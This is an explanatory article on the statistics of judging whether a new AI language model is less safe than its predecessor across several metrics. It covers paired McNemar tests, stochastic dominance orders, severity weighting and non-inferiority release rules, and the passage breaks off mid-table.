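# Testing whether a new AI model is worse than its predecessor across several safety metrics jointly

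## How two versions of a model are compared on safety

Companies that offer AI language models replace them every few months. Before a release, the developer usually runs the new model and its predecessor, the model now in use, through the same safety evaluations and compares the results. The scores often move in different directions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), unsafe answers became rarer in two of eight content categories and more common in six. Only two of the eight changes were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would readily explain. Someone then has to decide whether the new model is less safe overall. Statistics can help by combining several noisy scores into one conclusion with a known risk of error.

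### Metrics, prompts and failure rates

A prompt is the input a tester gives a model. It can be a question, a request or, for a model that acts as an agent, a task with files and tools. A safety metric is a rule that scores the model's output for one kind of failure. The simplest metrics are pass-fail, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The average over all prompts is then the failure rate, and a higher number always means a less safe model. For example, 30 failures on 1,000 prompts make a failure rate of 3%. Some developers publish the share of safe answers instead. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.703 on gory content, which is a failure rate of 29.7%.

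Sometimes a program can apply the rule. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 risky software tasks and used programs to check what had happened, such as whether a planted secret had reached an outside server. It also gave each agent a harmless version of every task, because an agent can avoid harm by being unable to do the work. A task counted towards an agent's safety score only if the agent had completed the harmless version.

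When a failure is in the wording of an answer, developers often use a judge, a second language model with written instructions for labelling answers as safe or unsafe. Those instructions are part of the metric. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports a test of twelve versions of the instructions with a single judge. The harmful-response rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. Across the models tested, most of the variation came from rewording alone.

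A fair comparison needs the same judge and instructions for both models. It also needs a new run of the predecessor, because published figures go out of date. OpenAI reported a figure of 29.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant on gore in May 2026, but 39.6% in its August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). In the August card, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change between cards, so older scores are generally not comparable with newer ones.

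### Sampling noise and hypothesis tests

An unchanged model can get a different score when it is tested again. *SafeStart* (2026), a paper on more efficient ways of running language models, reran the original model with the prompts in a different order. The failure rate rose from 9.96% to 10.38%, with five prompts switching from pass to fail and three from fail to pass.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect on ordinary accuracy benchmarks. Between two runs of an identical command on 25,282 questions, 1.3% of the scores changed. Moving the model to different hardware or serving software, which in theory should make no difference, changed up to 2.8%. Rounding error in low-precision arithmetic causes these changes, even when the tester has switched off the model's deliberate randomness.

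The choice of prompts also adds noise. A thousand prompts are a sample of the far larger number of requests that users might make, and a different thousand would give a somewhat different failure rate. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that testing for a difference between models depends on treating the prompts as a sample. If a developer cared only about these exact prompts and answers, the difference would already be known and would need no test. But developers usually care about the expected failure rate, which is the rate over the whole population of prompts. A regression is a rise in this expected rate, not just in the sample's rate, on at least one metric.

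A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. In a test for a regression on one metric, the null hypothesis is that the new model's expected failure rate is no higher than its predecessor's. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad for the new model as the one observed, if the two models are equally safe. It is not the probability that the models are equally safe. A p-value of 0.03 means that equally safe models would produce a result at least this bad about 3 times in 100.

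The developer also sets a level, the highest rate of false rejection the test may have, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. The level is usually 5%, though Kübler and colleagues remark that the number has no deeper meaning. For the level to hold, the p-value must be valid, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any threshold t with probability at most t (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026, *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*). A test is conservative if its real rate of false rejection is below its level, and liberal if that rate is above it. Rejections from a liberal test are less trustworthy than they appear.

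The opposite mistake is to miss a real regression. Power is the probability that a test reaches the conclusion it was designed to establish when that conclusion is true, and statisticians commonly aim for 80%. Kotawala examined 40 pairwise comparisons of five open models on a public leaderboard. In 11 of them, including every comparison with a gap of two percentage points or less, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of the size shown with 80% power.

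### One set of outputs or several benchmarks

Developers collect scores on several metrics in two ways. In a shared-output design, they score every output on all the metrics. An answer that complies with a harmful request, reveals no private data and contains no false statement gets the score vector (1, 0, 0). *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) uses this design to score 2,100 responses on several dimensions of psychological safety. The responses came from running three OpenAI models through 14 conversation scenarios, five times each.

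In a separate-benchmark design, each metric has its own prompts. One set tests for harmful compliance and another for false statements, so no output is scored on every metric. Kübler and colleagues used this design with six accuracy benchmarks of 541 to 12,032 questions each and treated the benchmarks as independent samples.

Separate benchmarks give a failure rate for each metric but cannot show whether the failures coincide. Suppose a model fails on 2% of prompts for privacy and 2% for harmful compliance. If both metrics are scored on the same outputs, a developer can see whether the same 2% of answers fail on both or whether nearly 4% fail on one. Some joint tests need this information, so they work only with shared outputs.

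Neither design makes every score independent. The psychological-safety study had ten responses per conversation, and a model that responds badly early in a conversation may well continue to do so. The researchers therefore averaged the scores within each conversation, which left 70 observations per model instead of 700.

### Why both models should answer the same prompts

Whichever design the developer chooses, both models should answer the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for almost any model, and a new model that happened to receive more of them would look worse even if it were just as safe.

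The variance of the difference puts this in mathematical form. Let X be the new model's score on a prompt and Y the predecessor's score on the same prompt. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Two versions of a model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their failures have positive covariance, and the difference between their failure rates is less noisy than it would be with two independent samples. An analyst who runs both models on the same prompts but treats the two failure rates as independent leaves out the covariance term and overstates the uncertainty.

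Kübler and colleagues calculated how much ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error in conditions typical of their own comparisons, where each model gets about half the questions right and the two disagree on about 10% of them. With N questions, the calculation that ignores the pairing gives a variance of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / N, or 0.5/N. When the models are equally accurate, the correct variance is the share of disagreements divided by N, here 0.1/N. The first variance is five times too large, which makes the standard error √5, or about 2.2, times too large, so a real decline can be mistaken for noise.

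The factor depends on how often the models fail and how often they disagree. If both models fail on 5% of prompts and disagree on 3%, the same arithmetic gives about 1.8. Kübler and colleagues mostly compared a model with compressed copies of itself, which agree on most questions. Kotawala compared models from different developers and found that the formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many prompts as the paired formula, which corresponds to a ratio of standard errors of only about 1.5. A retrained successor may disagree with its predecessor more often than a compressed copy would, so the reduction has to be estimated from the results of the two models being compared.

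### The exact one-sided McNemar test

For pass-fail scores, the standard paired test goes back to the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. Every prompt falls into one of four cells:

| | Predecessor passes | Predecessor fails |
|---|---|---|
| **New model passes** | both pass | c |
| **New model fails** | b | both fail |

The counts b and c cover the discordant prompts, on which one model passes and the other fails. The change in the failure rate is (b − c)/N, so prompts on which the models agree have no effect on its direction. If the expected failure rates are equal, a discordant prompt is as likely to count against the new model as against its predecessor. Given b + c discordant prompts, b then behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which is the distribution Binomial(b + c, 1/2). The p-value is the probability of b or more heads:

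p = P(K ≥ b), where K follows Binomial(b + c, 1/2).

The test is exact because it uses the binomial distribution, whereas McNemar's original version used an approximation. It is one-sided because only an excess of new failures counts as evidence of a regression. When b is larger than c, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one, which makes the test more sensitive to a decline. If the models never disagree, the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

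The number of changed scores alone is a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with two compressed versions of it. One version changed 8.7% of the scores, with 1,095 new failures and 1,106 new successes (p = 0.60). The other changed 9.0%, with 1,241 new failures and 1,042 new successes (p ≈ 0.00002). A rule that flagged any version with at least 5% of its scores changed would have flagged both.

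When a result is close to the significance threshold, the conclusion can depend on the choice of test. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports one comparison in which two methods disagreed. A bootstrap interval, computed by randomly resampling the prompts thousands of times, lay just above zero, indicating a change. The exact two-sided test gave p = 0.0535, which misses the 5% level. If developers pick the method after seeing both results, the false-positive rate is no longer 5%, so they should choose it before seeing the data.

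The exact test also tends to be conservative, because b can only be a whole number. With 28 discordant prompts, the test rejects at the 5% level if there are 19 or more new failures, but its actual false rejection rate is 4.4%. In Kotawala's simulations, this conservatism reduced power by about three percentage points.

A more serious problem is that the binomial calculation treats prompts as independent, when prompt sets often contain near-copies and clusters on one topic. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a 12,032-question benchmark. Four pairs fell short of the 80% target when the calculation treated every question as independent, and six did when it allowed for clustering by school subject.

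### A running example

In this invented example, a developer uses a shared-output design to compare two models. The developer gives both models the same 1,000 prompts and scores every answer pass or fail on three metrics: harmful compliance, privacy disclosure and false statements.

| Metric | Only new model fails (b) | Only predecessor fails (c) | Change in failure rate (points) | One-sided p-value |
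|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 20 | 8 | +1.2 | 0.018 |
| Privacy disclosure | 12 | 11 | +0.1 | 0.50 |
| False statements | 7 | 15 | −0.8 | 0.97 |

For harmful compliance, the p-value is the chance of at least 20 heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin, about 1.8%. Taken alone, that is significant at the 5% level. The models look almost the same on privacy disclosure. The p-value for false statements is 0.97 because the new model failed less often. That improvement is uncertain, since a test for a fall in the failure rate would give p = 0.067.

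The privacy result is less reassuring than it looks. By Kübler and colleagues' power formula, a test on 1,000 prompts with about 25 disagreements reaches 80% power only when the true rise is about 1.2 points. The test would miss a true rise of half a point in privacy disclosure about three times in four.

The table also doesn't show how much the disagreements on the three metrics overlap. The 28, 23 and 22 disagreements could fall on as few as 28 prompts or as many as 73. The developer can find the actual number, because every answer has a score on every metric.

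A reviewer who worries most about harmful requests can point to a significant result there as evidence that the new model is worse. A colleague can reply that testing three metrics makes a low p-value by chance more likely, and that one of the metrics improved. There are several ways to combine the three p-values into one, and they can give different results. Before choosing a method, the developer has to define what "worse" means when one failure rate rises and another falls.

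## What "worse on several metrics" can mean

The reviewer and the colleague mean different things by "worse", so more data would not settle their disagreement. They could still disagree even if the developer knew every expected failure rate exactly and the true changes matched the running example: up 1.2 points on harmful compliance, up 0.1 on privacy disclosure and down 0.8 on false statements. The possible definitions are easiest to state for true rates, which have no sampling noise.

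### Definitions that compare failure rates

Let d_j be the change in the expected failure rate on metric j, the new model's rate minus its predecessor's. Three definitions use nothing else:

| Meaning of "worse" | Condition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weighted average | w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … > 0, for chosen weights w_j | Depends on the weights |
| Higher on at least one metric | d_j > 0 for some j | Worse |
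| Higher on every metric | d_j > 0 for every j | Not worse |

If all the weights are positive, a model that is worse on every metric also has a higher weighted average. A model with a higher weighted average is worse on at least one metric, since the weighted sum of the changes can be positive only if at least one change is positive. However, a model can have a higher average without being worse on every metric, and it can be worse on one metric without having a higher average.

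With equal weights, the average change in the running example is +0.17 points, so the new model is worse. If a false statement counts twice as much as either of the other failures, the average change is −0.08 points, so the new model is better. The result changes from worse to better when a false statement counts more than about 1.6 times as much as either of the other failures.

Zhang and colleagues compare models on separate slices of their use, such as languages or groups of customers. They start from the "at least one" definition and add a tolerance, the largest worsening that the developer accepts as negligible, which is fixed before the test. Under their rule, a new model is unacceptable if d_j exceeds the tolerance for any j. A rise of a hundredth of a point then no longer counts. But if ten failure rates each rise by 0.4 points and every tolerance is 0.5, the model passes although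 it is worse on all ten. A developer who also wants the average not to rise has to require that separately.

### What a weighted average can conceal

In many benchmarks, nobody chose the weights to reflect severity. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, using 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks on nine requirements. Its headline figure is the share of all checks that a model violates, so requirements with more checks have more weight. That figure fell from about 30.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 28.6% for Opus 5.5. But the violation rate rose by 16.3 points for the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI when a user seems to take it for a person.

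The mix of prompts acts as a second set of weights. About 31% of the checks used messages typed by real users, and the rest used messages that language models had rewritten. Opus 5.5 was slightly worse than Opus 4.7 on the real messages (33.5% against 31.9%) and better on the rewritten ones (26.5% against 30.1%). If real messages had made up more than about 69% of the checks, with the same rates on each kind, Opus 5.5 would have been worse overall.

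Choosing weights deliberately is better, but the choice is hard to defend. *The linear stochastic order and directed inference for multivariate ordered distributions* (Davidov and Peddada, 2013) describes early clinical trials in which researchers compare doses by a weighted average of side effects, and calls these averages of "severity weights" ad hoc.

The difficulty is greatest when a developer makes a model more cautious. Say the predecessor complies with 5% of harmful requests and needlessly refuses 4% of harmless ones, while the new model complies with 2% and refuses 9%. Neither model is worse on both metrics. With equal weights on the two rates, the new model is worse overall, because needless refusals rose by five percentage points and harmful compliance fell by only three.

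But weighting the two rates equally does not weight individual answers equally when harmful requests are rarer than harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then over a million requests the new model gives 30 fewer harmful answers and 49,950 more needless refusals, or 1,665 extra refusals for each harmful answer avoided. A developer should prefer the new model if they think one harmful answer is worse than 1,665 needless refusals, and the predecessor otherwise. No evaluation can determine how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that each metric can have its own limit, but adding metrics together requires an explicit conversion into a common unit.

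### First-order dominance on one graded metric

An average can also conceal what happens within a single metric, if the metric is graded instead of pass-fail. Suppose a judge gives every output a severity score from 0 (harmless) to 10. Let X be the score of a random output from the new model and Y the score of one from the predecessor. The new model is worse in distribution, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, if

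P(X > x) ≥ P(Y > x) for every x,

with a strict inequality for at least one x. Wherever the developer draws the line for an unacceptable output, the new model crosses it at least as often. In finance, where higher outcomes are better, the dominating option is the preferable one. With failure scores, the dominating model is the less safe one.

The same condition can be stated with quantiles. Q_X(u) is the lowest score such that at least a share u of the new model's outputs are at or below it, so roughly the worst 5% of outputs score above Q_X(0.95). First-order dominance holds when Q_X(u) ≥ Q_Y(u) for every u between 0 and 1, and the inequality is strict for at least one u.

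*Decisions with Uncertain Consequences* (2022) gives another equivalent condition for losses. The new model dominates exactly when E[h(X)] ≥ E[h(Y)] for every increasing function h for which the averages exist. Here h can be any rule that turns a severity score into an amount of harm. This makes the order attractive because the developer doesn't need to know how much worse a 10 is than a 3, only that it is no better. A pass-fail metric has only one threshold, between 0 and 1, so first-order dominance reduces to comparing failure rates.

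### Second-order dominance and the worst outputs

First-order dominance often fails because a new model produces fewer mild failures and more severe ones. In this invented example, two possible new models, A and B, each show that pattern:

| | Score 0 | Score 3 | Score 10 | Average score | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| New model A | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0.57 | 7.2 |
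| New model B | 78% | 17% | 5% | 1.01 | 10.0 |

Model A's average score is 41% lower than its predecessor's, but its share of outputs with the worst score is three times as large. Fewer of its outputs score above 0 (12% against 30%) but more score above 3 (3% against 1%), so neither model has first-order stochastic dominance over the other.

Second-order dominance is a weaker requirement that looks at tails. The tail average at p is the mean score of the worst 1 − p share of outputs:

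TVaR_p(X) = (1/(1 − p)) ∫ Q_X(u) du, with the integral running from p to 1.

TVaR stands for tail value at risk, a measure from finance. The new model is worse to the second order if TVaR_p(X) ≥ TVaR_p(Y) for every p between 0 and 1, again with strict inequality for at least one p. *Remarks on equality of two distributions under some partial orders* (Yin, 2015) gives an equivalent condition, known as the stop-loss order, in which the expected excess over a threshold, E[max(X − d, 0)], is at least as high for the new model at every threshold d.

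In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) use scores where higher is better, and a second-order dominant model is one that every risk-averse person prefers. With failure scores, where higher is worse, the new model is worse to the second order when its expected harm is at least as high as the old model's under every harm function that increases with severity and in which each further step in severity adds at least as much harm as the step before.

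Model B is worse than the predecessor in this sense, even though fewer of its outputs have any problem (22% against 30%). Model A is not, because the predecessor has the higher tail average when the share of worst outputs is above about 17%. A has the higher tail average for shares between 1% and about 17%. Up to 1%, the two are equal because the worst 1% of outputs all score 10 for both A and the predecessor. The tail average over all outputs is the ordinary average, so a model with a lower average can never be worse to the second order. A is more harmful overall than the predecessor if and only if an output scored 10 does more than ten times the harm of an output scored 3.

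A popular shortcut is to add a measure of spread, usually the standard deviation, to the average. Nitsure and colleagues list the standard deviation as inconsistent with second-order dominance. For example, if higher scores are worse, a model that scores 5 on every output has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, which add up to 5. A model that scores 5 on 80% of its outputs and 0 on the rest has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, which add up to 6. The shortcut ranks the second model as less safe, although none of its outputs scores worse than the first model's.

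The choice of summary affects real rankings too. Nitsure and colleagues combined eight automatic metrics into one score for each of 5,000 outputs and ranked several open models. Google's Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. It came near last in the rankings based on stochastic dominance, and its low tail averages marked it as the riskiest model.

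### Upper sets and couplings

With several metrics, each output has a vector of scores, and two vectors may have no order. An output that fails only on harmful compliance, (1, 0), is neither better nor worse than one that fails only on privacy, (0, 1), until someone weighs the two failures. The usual multivariate stochastic order avoids this weighing by treating one vector as at least as bad as another only if its score is at least as high on every metric.

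An upper set is a set of score vectors that, with any vector, contains every vector at least as bad on all metrics. Whatever kind of output an evaluator might call unacceptable, the unacceptable vectors should form an upper set, because making an output worse should not make it acceptable. For two pass-fail metrics there are four upper sets to compare, leaving out the empty set and the set of all vectors:

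- outputs that fail both metrics
- outputs that fail the first metric, whatever happens on the second
- outputs that fail the second metric, whatever happens on the first
- outputs that fail at least one metric

As Davidov and Peddada define it, the order holds when one model has at least as much probability as the other on every upper set U. The new model is therefore worse in distribution if

P(X ∈ U) ≥ P(Y ∈ U) for every upper set U,

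with a strict inequality for at least one, where X and Y are now score vectors. The number of upper sets grows very fast with the number of metrics. The order also requires a shared-output design.

The equivalent form uses a coupling, which pairs the two models' outputs without changing either model's distribution of score vectors. The new model is at least as bad in the usual order exactly when some coupling pairs every output of the predecessor with one from the new model that is at least as bad on every metric. *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991) sets out this equivalence, which goes back to Volker Strassen's work in 1965.

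For example, suppose the predecessor passes both metrics on 90% of outputs and fails only the first on 10%. The new model passes both on 85%, fails only the first on 8% and fails both on 7%. An evaluator can build the coupling by hand:

| Predecessor's output | New model's output | Share |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 85% |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 5% |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 8% |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2% |

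No row contains an improvement, so the new model is worse. Whenever the predecessor's vector in a row is in an upper set, the new model's vector is in it too, so the new model has at least as much probability on every upper set. The theorem's other direction, that such a coupling exists whenever this inequality holds for every upper set, is harder to prove.

Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, define dominance between language models through couplings. They object to first merging the metrics into one number, because this ignores the dependence between metrics.

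A coupling compares two populations of outputs and need not match answers to the same prompt, so a new model can be worse in distribution and still answer many individual prompts better. Two models can also have identical distributions and fail on entirely different prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that a limit on average decline also misses changes in individual answers, because the average can hold steady while some answers that used to be right become wrong. A developer whose customers depend on particular answers needs to count those changes separately.

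### Equal failure rates and different joint failures

The order is harder to apply when failures on different metrics start to coincide. Suppose the predecessor fails only the first metric on 10% of outputs, only the second on another 10%, and passes both on 80%. The new model fails both on 10% and passes both on 90%.

| | Predecessor | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first metric | 10% | 10% |
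| Fails the second metric | 10% | 10% |
| Fails both metrics | 0% | 10% |
| Fails at least one metric | 20% | 10% |

The two models are equal under the definitions that use only failure rates. Neither rate has changed, so every weighted average is the same and no metric has regressed. Separate benchmarks would also show two equally safe models. But joint failures have become more common, while outputs with any failure have become rarer. Because the probabilities of these two upper sets have changed in opposite directions, neither model dominates the other.

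Which model is less safe depends on how the harms combine. Let a be the harm from failing only the first metric, b the harm from failing only the second, and c the harm from failing both in one output. The expected harm per output is 0.1a + 0.1b for the predecessor and 0.1c for the new model. The new model is more harmful exactly when c > a + b.

Two failures could easily be worse in one answer than in separate answers, for example when an answer gives stalking advice and also reveals the victim's address. The opposite could hold when an answer that already leaks a password also contains a false statement, because the user has to deal with one bad answer either way. Mosler and Scarsini describe the same structure with two lotteries. One gives a person both of two gains or neither, with equal chances, and the other always gives exactly one of them. Each gain has the same probability in both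 lotteries, so a preference between them shows how the person values the combination.

A seemingly neutral analysis can settle this question without anyone noticing. Suppose an evaluator counts the failures in each output and applies second-order dominance to the counts. Both models average 0.2 failures per output, but the new model's failures occur in pairs, so it has the heavier tail and is judged worse. The evaluator has in effect assumed that two failures in one output are at least twice as bad as one.

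The lack of an order here follows from a general result. Scarsini and Shaked (1990) show in *Some conditions for stochastic equality* that if two random vectors are stochastically ordered and have the same marginal distributions, they have the same joint distribution. For pass-fail metrics, a marginal distribution is just the failure rate on one metric. To prove the result, suppose a coupling matches the two models' outcomes so that the new model's score is never below the predecessor's on any metric. The difference on each metric is then never negative, and if the failure rates are equal, it averages zero. It must therefore always be zero, so the matched vectors are identical and so are the distributions.

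The usual order therefore never ranks a new model as worse than its predecessor when no failure rate has changed. The two models either have identical joint behaviour or are unordered. In the example, a new model whose failures always coincide would count as worse in distribution only if its failure rates on both metrics reached 20%, double the predecessor's.

### The orthant orders

Orthant orders are weaker because they compare fewer events. Corradini and Strokorb (2024), in *Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes*, define the upper orthant order through the probability that all scores exceed chosen thresholds at once, and the lower orthant order through the probability that none does. On pass-fail metrics the two have simple meanings:

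- The new model is worse in the upper orthant order if, for every group of metrics, its outputs fail the whole group at least as often.
- The new model is worse in the lower orthant order if, for every group of metrics, its outputs fail at least one metric in the group at least as often.

A group may contain a single metric, so both orders include the comparison of individual failure rates. As before, at least one inequality must be strict.

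In the example, the new model is worse in the upper orthant order and better in the lower orthant order. For two metrics with unchanged rates this always happens if the joint failure rate moves, because

P(both fail) + P(at least one fails) = P(first fails) + P(second fails).

If two metrics' individual failure rates stay fixed, each percentage point increase in joint failure lowers the rate of outputs with any failure by one point. This pattern corresponds to what Corradini and Strokorb call the concordance order, or positive quadrant dependence order, which ranks distributions by how strongly their components move together. The order can show that failures have become more clustered, but not that the model has become less safe.

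An evaluator may still have reason to prefer one of the orthant orders. If a disaster requires several safeguards to fail together, the upper orthant order compares the relevant events. The lower orthant order is more suitable when any single failure makes an answer unusable. For this second case, Huang and colleagues report the share of messages with at least one violation alongside their average. xAI's Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of checks and violated at least one requirement on 32.2% of messages, which works out at about 1.4 violations per affected answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 1.5.

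For two pass-fail metrics, the two orthant orders together cover all four upper sets, so a model that is worse in both is also worse in the usual order. This is not always true for three metrics. Suppose the predecessor fails each pair of metrics, and no others, on 2% of its outputs, while the new model fails each metric alone on 2% and all three together on another 2%. Each metric's failure rate is 4% for both models, and the figures for pairs are also the same. Failure on all three rises from 0 to 2% and failure on at least one rises from 6% to 8%, so the new model is worse in both orthant orders. But it is not worse in the usual order, because outputs with two or more failures fall from 6% to 2%, and these form an upper set that neither orthant order covers.

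### When two models cannot be ordered

If neither model dominates, an evaluator should conclude that the ranking depends on a value judgement, and should state that judgement. The models still differ in safety, and the lack of a clear order does not necessarily mean the evaluation was too small. In the two-metric example, neither true distribution dominates the other, so more prompts would only confirm the result.

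Two models can be unordered even when the comparison between them is not close. Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, calls exact dominance an all-or-nothing criterion because one dissenting preference rules it out. In Light's example, which uses delivery data from online sellers, one group of sellers had better averages on every measure of service but did not dominate, because it did slightly worse in a small part of the distribution of one transit-time measure. With many safety metrics, some reversal of this kind is likely, so most pairs of models will probably be unordered.

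More pairs become comparable if the evaluator adds information. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) uses the size of score differences for metrics whose scale makes that size meaningful. Light instead allows gains to compensate for losses. One model counts as better if, under the most favourable coupling, its expected worsening is at most a set fraction of its expected improvement. A fraction of 0 gives exact dominance, and a fraction of 1 compares only weighted averages.

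In the severity example, new model A improves on its predecessor by 0.54 points per output and worsens by 0.14. It is safer for anyone whose limit on worsening is at least 26% of the improvement, or about one point of worsening for every four of improvement. In the two-metric example, comparing only the individual metrics with this method cannot show that either model is safer, because the gains and losses are equal. The models can be ranked only if the limit is 100%, and then each counts as at least as good as the other. An evaluator who cares about joint failures has to score them as a separate metric.

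The developer should set the trade-off before seeing the results. Otherwise it could choose weights that favour the model it already wants to release. If people cannot agree on a trade-off, the developer can use the "at least one" definition and keep the predecessor whenever any metric worsens by more than its tolerance. This is also a value judgement, because it ignores improvements on other metrics. In the refusal example, with a tolerance of one point on each metric, the developer would keep the predecessor and accept 30 more harmful answers per million requests than the new model would give.

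## Showing that safety has not fallen versus failing to find a fall

A developer may want to keep the predecessor whenever any expected failure rate rises by more than its tolerance. Nobody knows the expected rates exactly, so the developer needs a rule for deciding from a sample. It could release the new model if the tests found no unacceptable rise, or only if the tests showed that there was none. With noisy data, these two rules lead to very different decisions.

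### Three release rules

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three rules. For one metric, let d̂ be the observed change in the failure rate, σ its standard error and ε the tolerance. At a 5% level, and with higher scores meaning less safe, the rules are:

| Rule | Release the new model if |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | d̂ ≤ ε |
| No detected harm | d̂ − 1.645σ ≤ ε |
| Non-inferiority | d̂ + 1.645σ ≤ ε |

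The lower and upper confidence limits for the true change are d̂ − 1.645σ and d̂ + 1.645σ. Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer blocks a model only if the lower limit is above the tolerance. Under the non-inferiority rule, the developer releases a model only if the upper limit is within the tolerance.

The null hypothesis of a test for harm is that the new model is acceptable, so the test's 5% level limits how often the developer blocks an acceptable model. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is instead that the new model is worse by more than the tolerance, so the level limits how often the developer releases an unacceptable model.

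Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model whose true score is 0.20 worse than its predecessor's, four times the tolerance of 0.05. The estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10. The developer releases this model with probability 0.558 under the no-detected-harm rule and 0.00083 under the non-inferiority rule.

Noise explains most of the gap. The same calculation with other standard errors gives these probabilities of releasing the harmful model:

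| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 9% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.10 | 7% | 56% | 0.08% |
| 0.20 | 23% | 81% | 0.8% |

A larger standard error pushes the lower confidence limit down, so the observed result has to be worse before it counts as harm. As the standard error grows without limit, the probability of release approaches 95% under the no-detected-harm rule, 50% under the point-estimate rule and 5% under the non-inferiority rule. A developer who uses the no-detected-harm rule can therefore make release more likely by testing on fewer prompts.

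Readers can mistake a report of "no significant regression" for evidence that safety has not fallen. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, six of the eight changes were not statistically significant. That alone does not show that the new model was as safe as the old one in those six categories. A reader would also need to know how large a decline in safety the data could rule out.

### The intersection-union test

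With several metrics, the developer wants to certify that no failure rate has risen by more than its tolerance. The intersection-union test does this by running a separate non-inferiority test on each metric and certifying the new model only if it passes all of them. If p_j is the p-value on metric j for the null hypothesis that the rise is at least ε_j, the rule is

certify if max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K) ≤ 0.05.

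If any metric fails, the developer keeps the predecessor.

Certifying the new model only if every p-value is at or below 0.05 limits the probability of false certification to at most 5%. If the model is unacceptable, its failure rate has risen by more than the tolerance on at least one metric, say metric k. The developer can then certify it only if p_k ≤ 0.05. Because the null hypothesis for metric k is true and its p-value is valid, this happens with probability at most 5%.

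The number of metrics does not appear in the proof, so the developer does not need to divide the 5% level among them. The proof also holds however the metrics are related, because it uses only one metric's p-value. Each metric added to an intersection-union test is another test that the new model must pass, whereas in a search for any regression it is another chance of a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues point out that correcting for many metrics can make the no-detected-harm rule more dangerous. With a stricter threshold for each test, the developer needs stronger evidence of harm to block a model, and so releases harmful models more often.

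The 5% limit applies to the probability that the test certifies an unacceptable model, not the probability that a certified model is unacceptable. The second probability also depends on how many of the models developers submit are unacceptable. Suppose developers submit 900 unacceptable models and 100 acceptable ones, and the test certifies 5% of the unacceptable models and 24% of the acceptable ones. Then 45 of the 69 certified models are unacceptable. A test with more power would lower that proportion by certifying more of the acceptable models.

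### What the simulations found

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with 512 observations per slice. Each observation was a difference between the two models' scores and was either 0.2 better or 0.2 worse. The tolerance was 0.02. In the harmful scenario, the new model was 0.022 worse on one slice and 0.08 better on all the others. Over 20,000 trials, the rules released it at these rates:

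| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Intersection-union test | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule's results get worse as slices are added because it used a threshold of 5% divided by the number of slices.

The 99.7% figure is for a model that exceeded the tolerance by only 0.002, a difference that 512 observations could hardly reveal. With 32 slices, the no-detected-harm rule would detect a worsening of 0.06, three times the tolerance, about 95% of the time. The simulation therefore shows that the rule gives almost no protection near the tolerance but can still stop a model that is much worse.

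In a second scenario, the new model was truly better by 0.01 on every slice, so the developer should have released it. The intersection-union test certified it at these rates:

| Observations per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 512 observations, the model had a 96% chance of passing on any one slice, but it rarely passed on all 32. Correcting for the number of slices was unnecessary and would have made passing on all of them much rarer. When Zhang and colleagues divided the significance level by 32, they certified none of the 20,000 improved models.

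These figures assume independent slices. When all slices shared the same random variation, the certification rate for the improved model rose from 24% to 96%, while false certification in the harmful scenario stayed below 3%. Correlation between slices affects the test's power but not its guarantee against harmful releases.

### The running example with a one-point tolerance

In the running example, the developer tested both models on 1,000 prompts. Suppose it had set a tolerance of one percentage point on every metric before the test. A normal approximation gives the following results, with changes in points:

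| Metric | Observed change | Lower limit | Upper limit | Non-inferiority p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | +1.2 | 0.33 | 2.07 | 0.65 |
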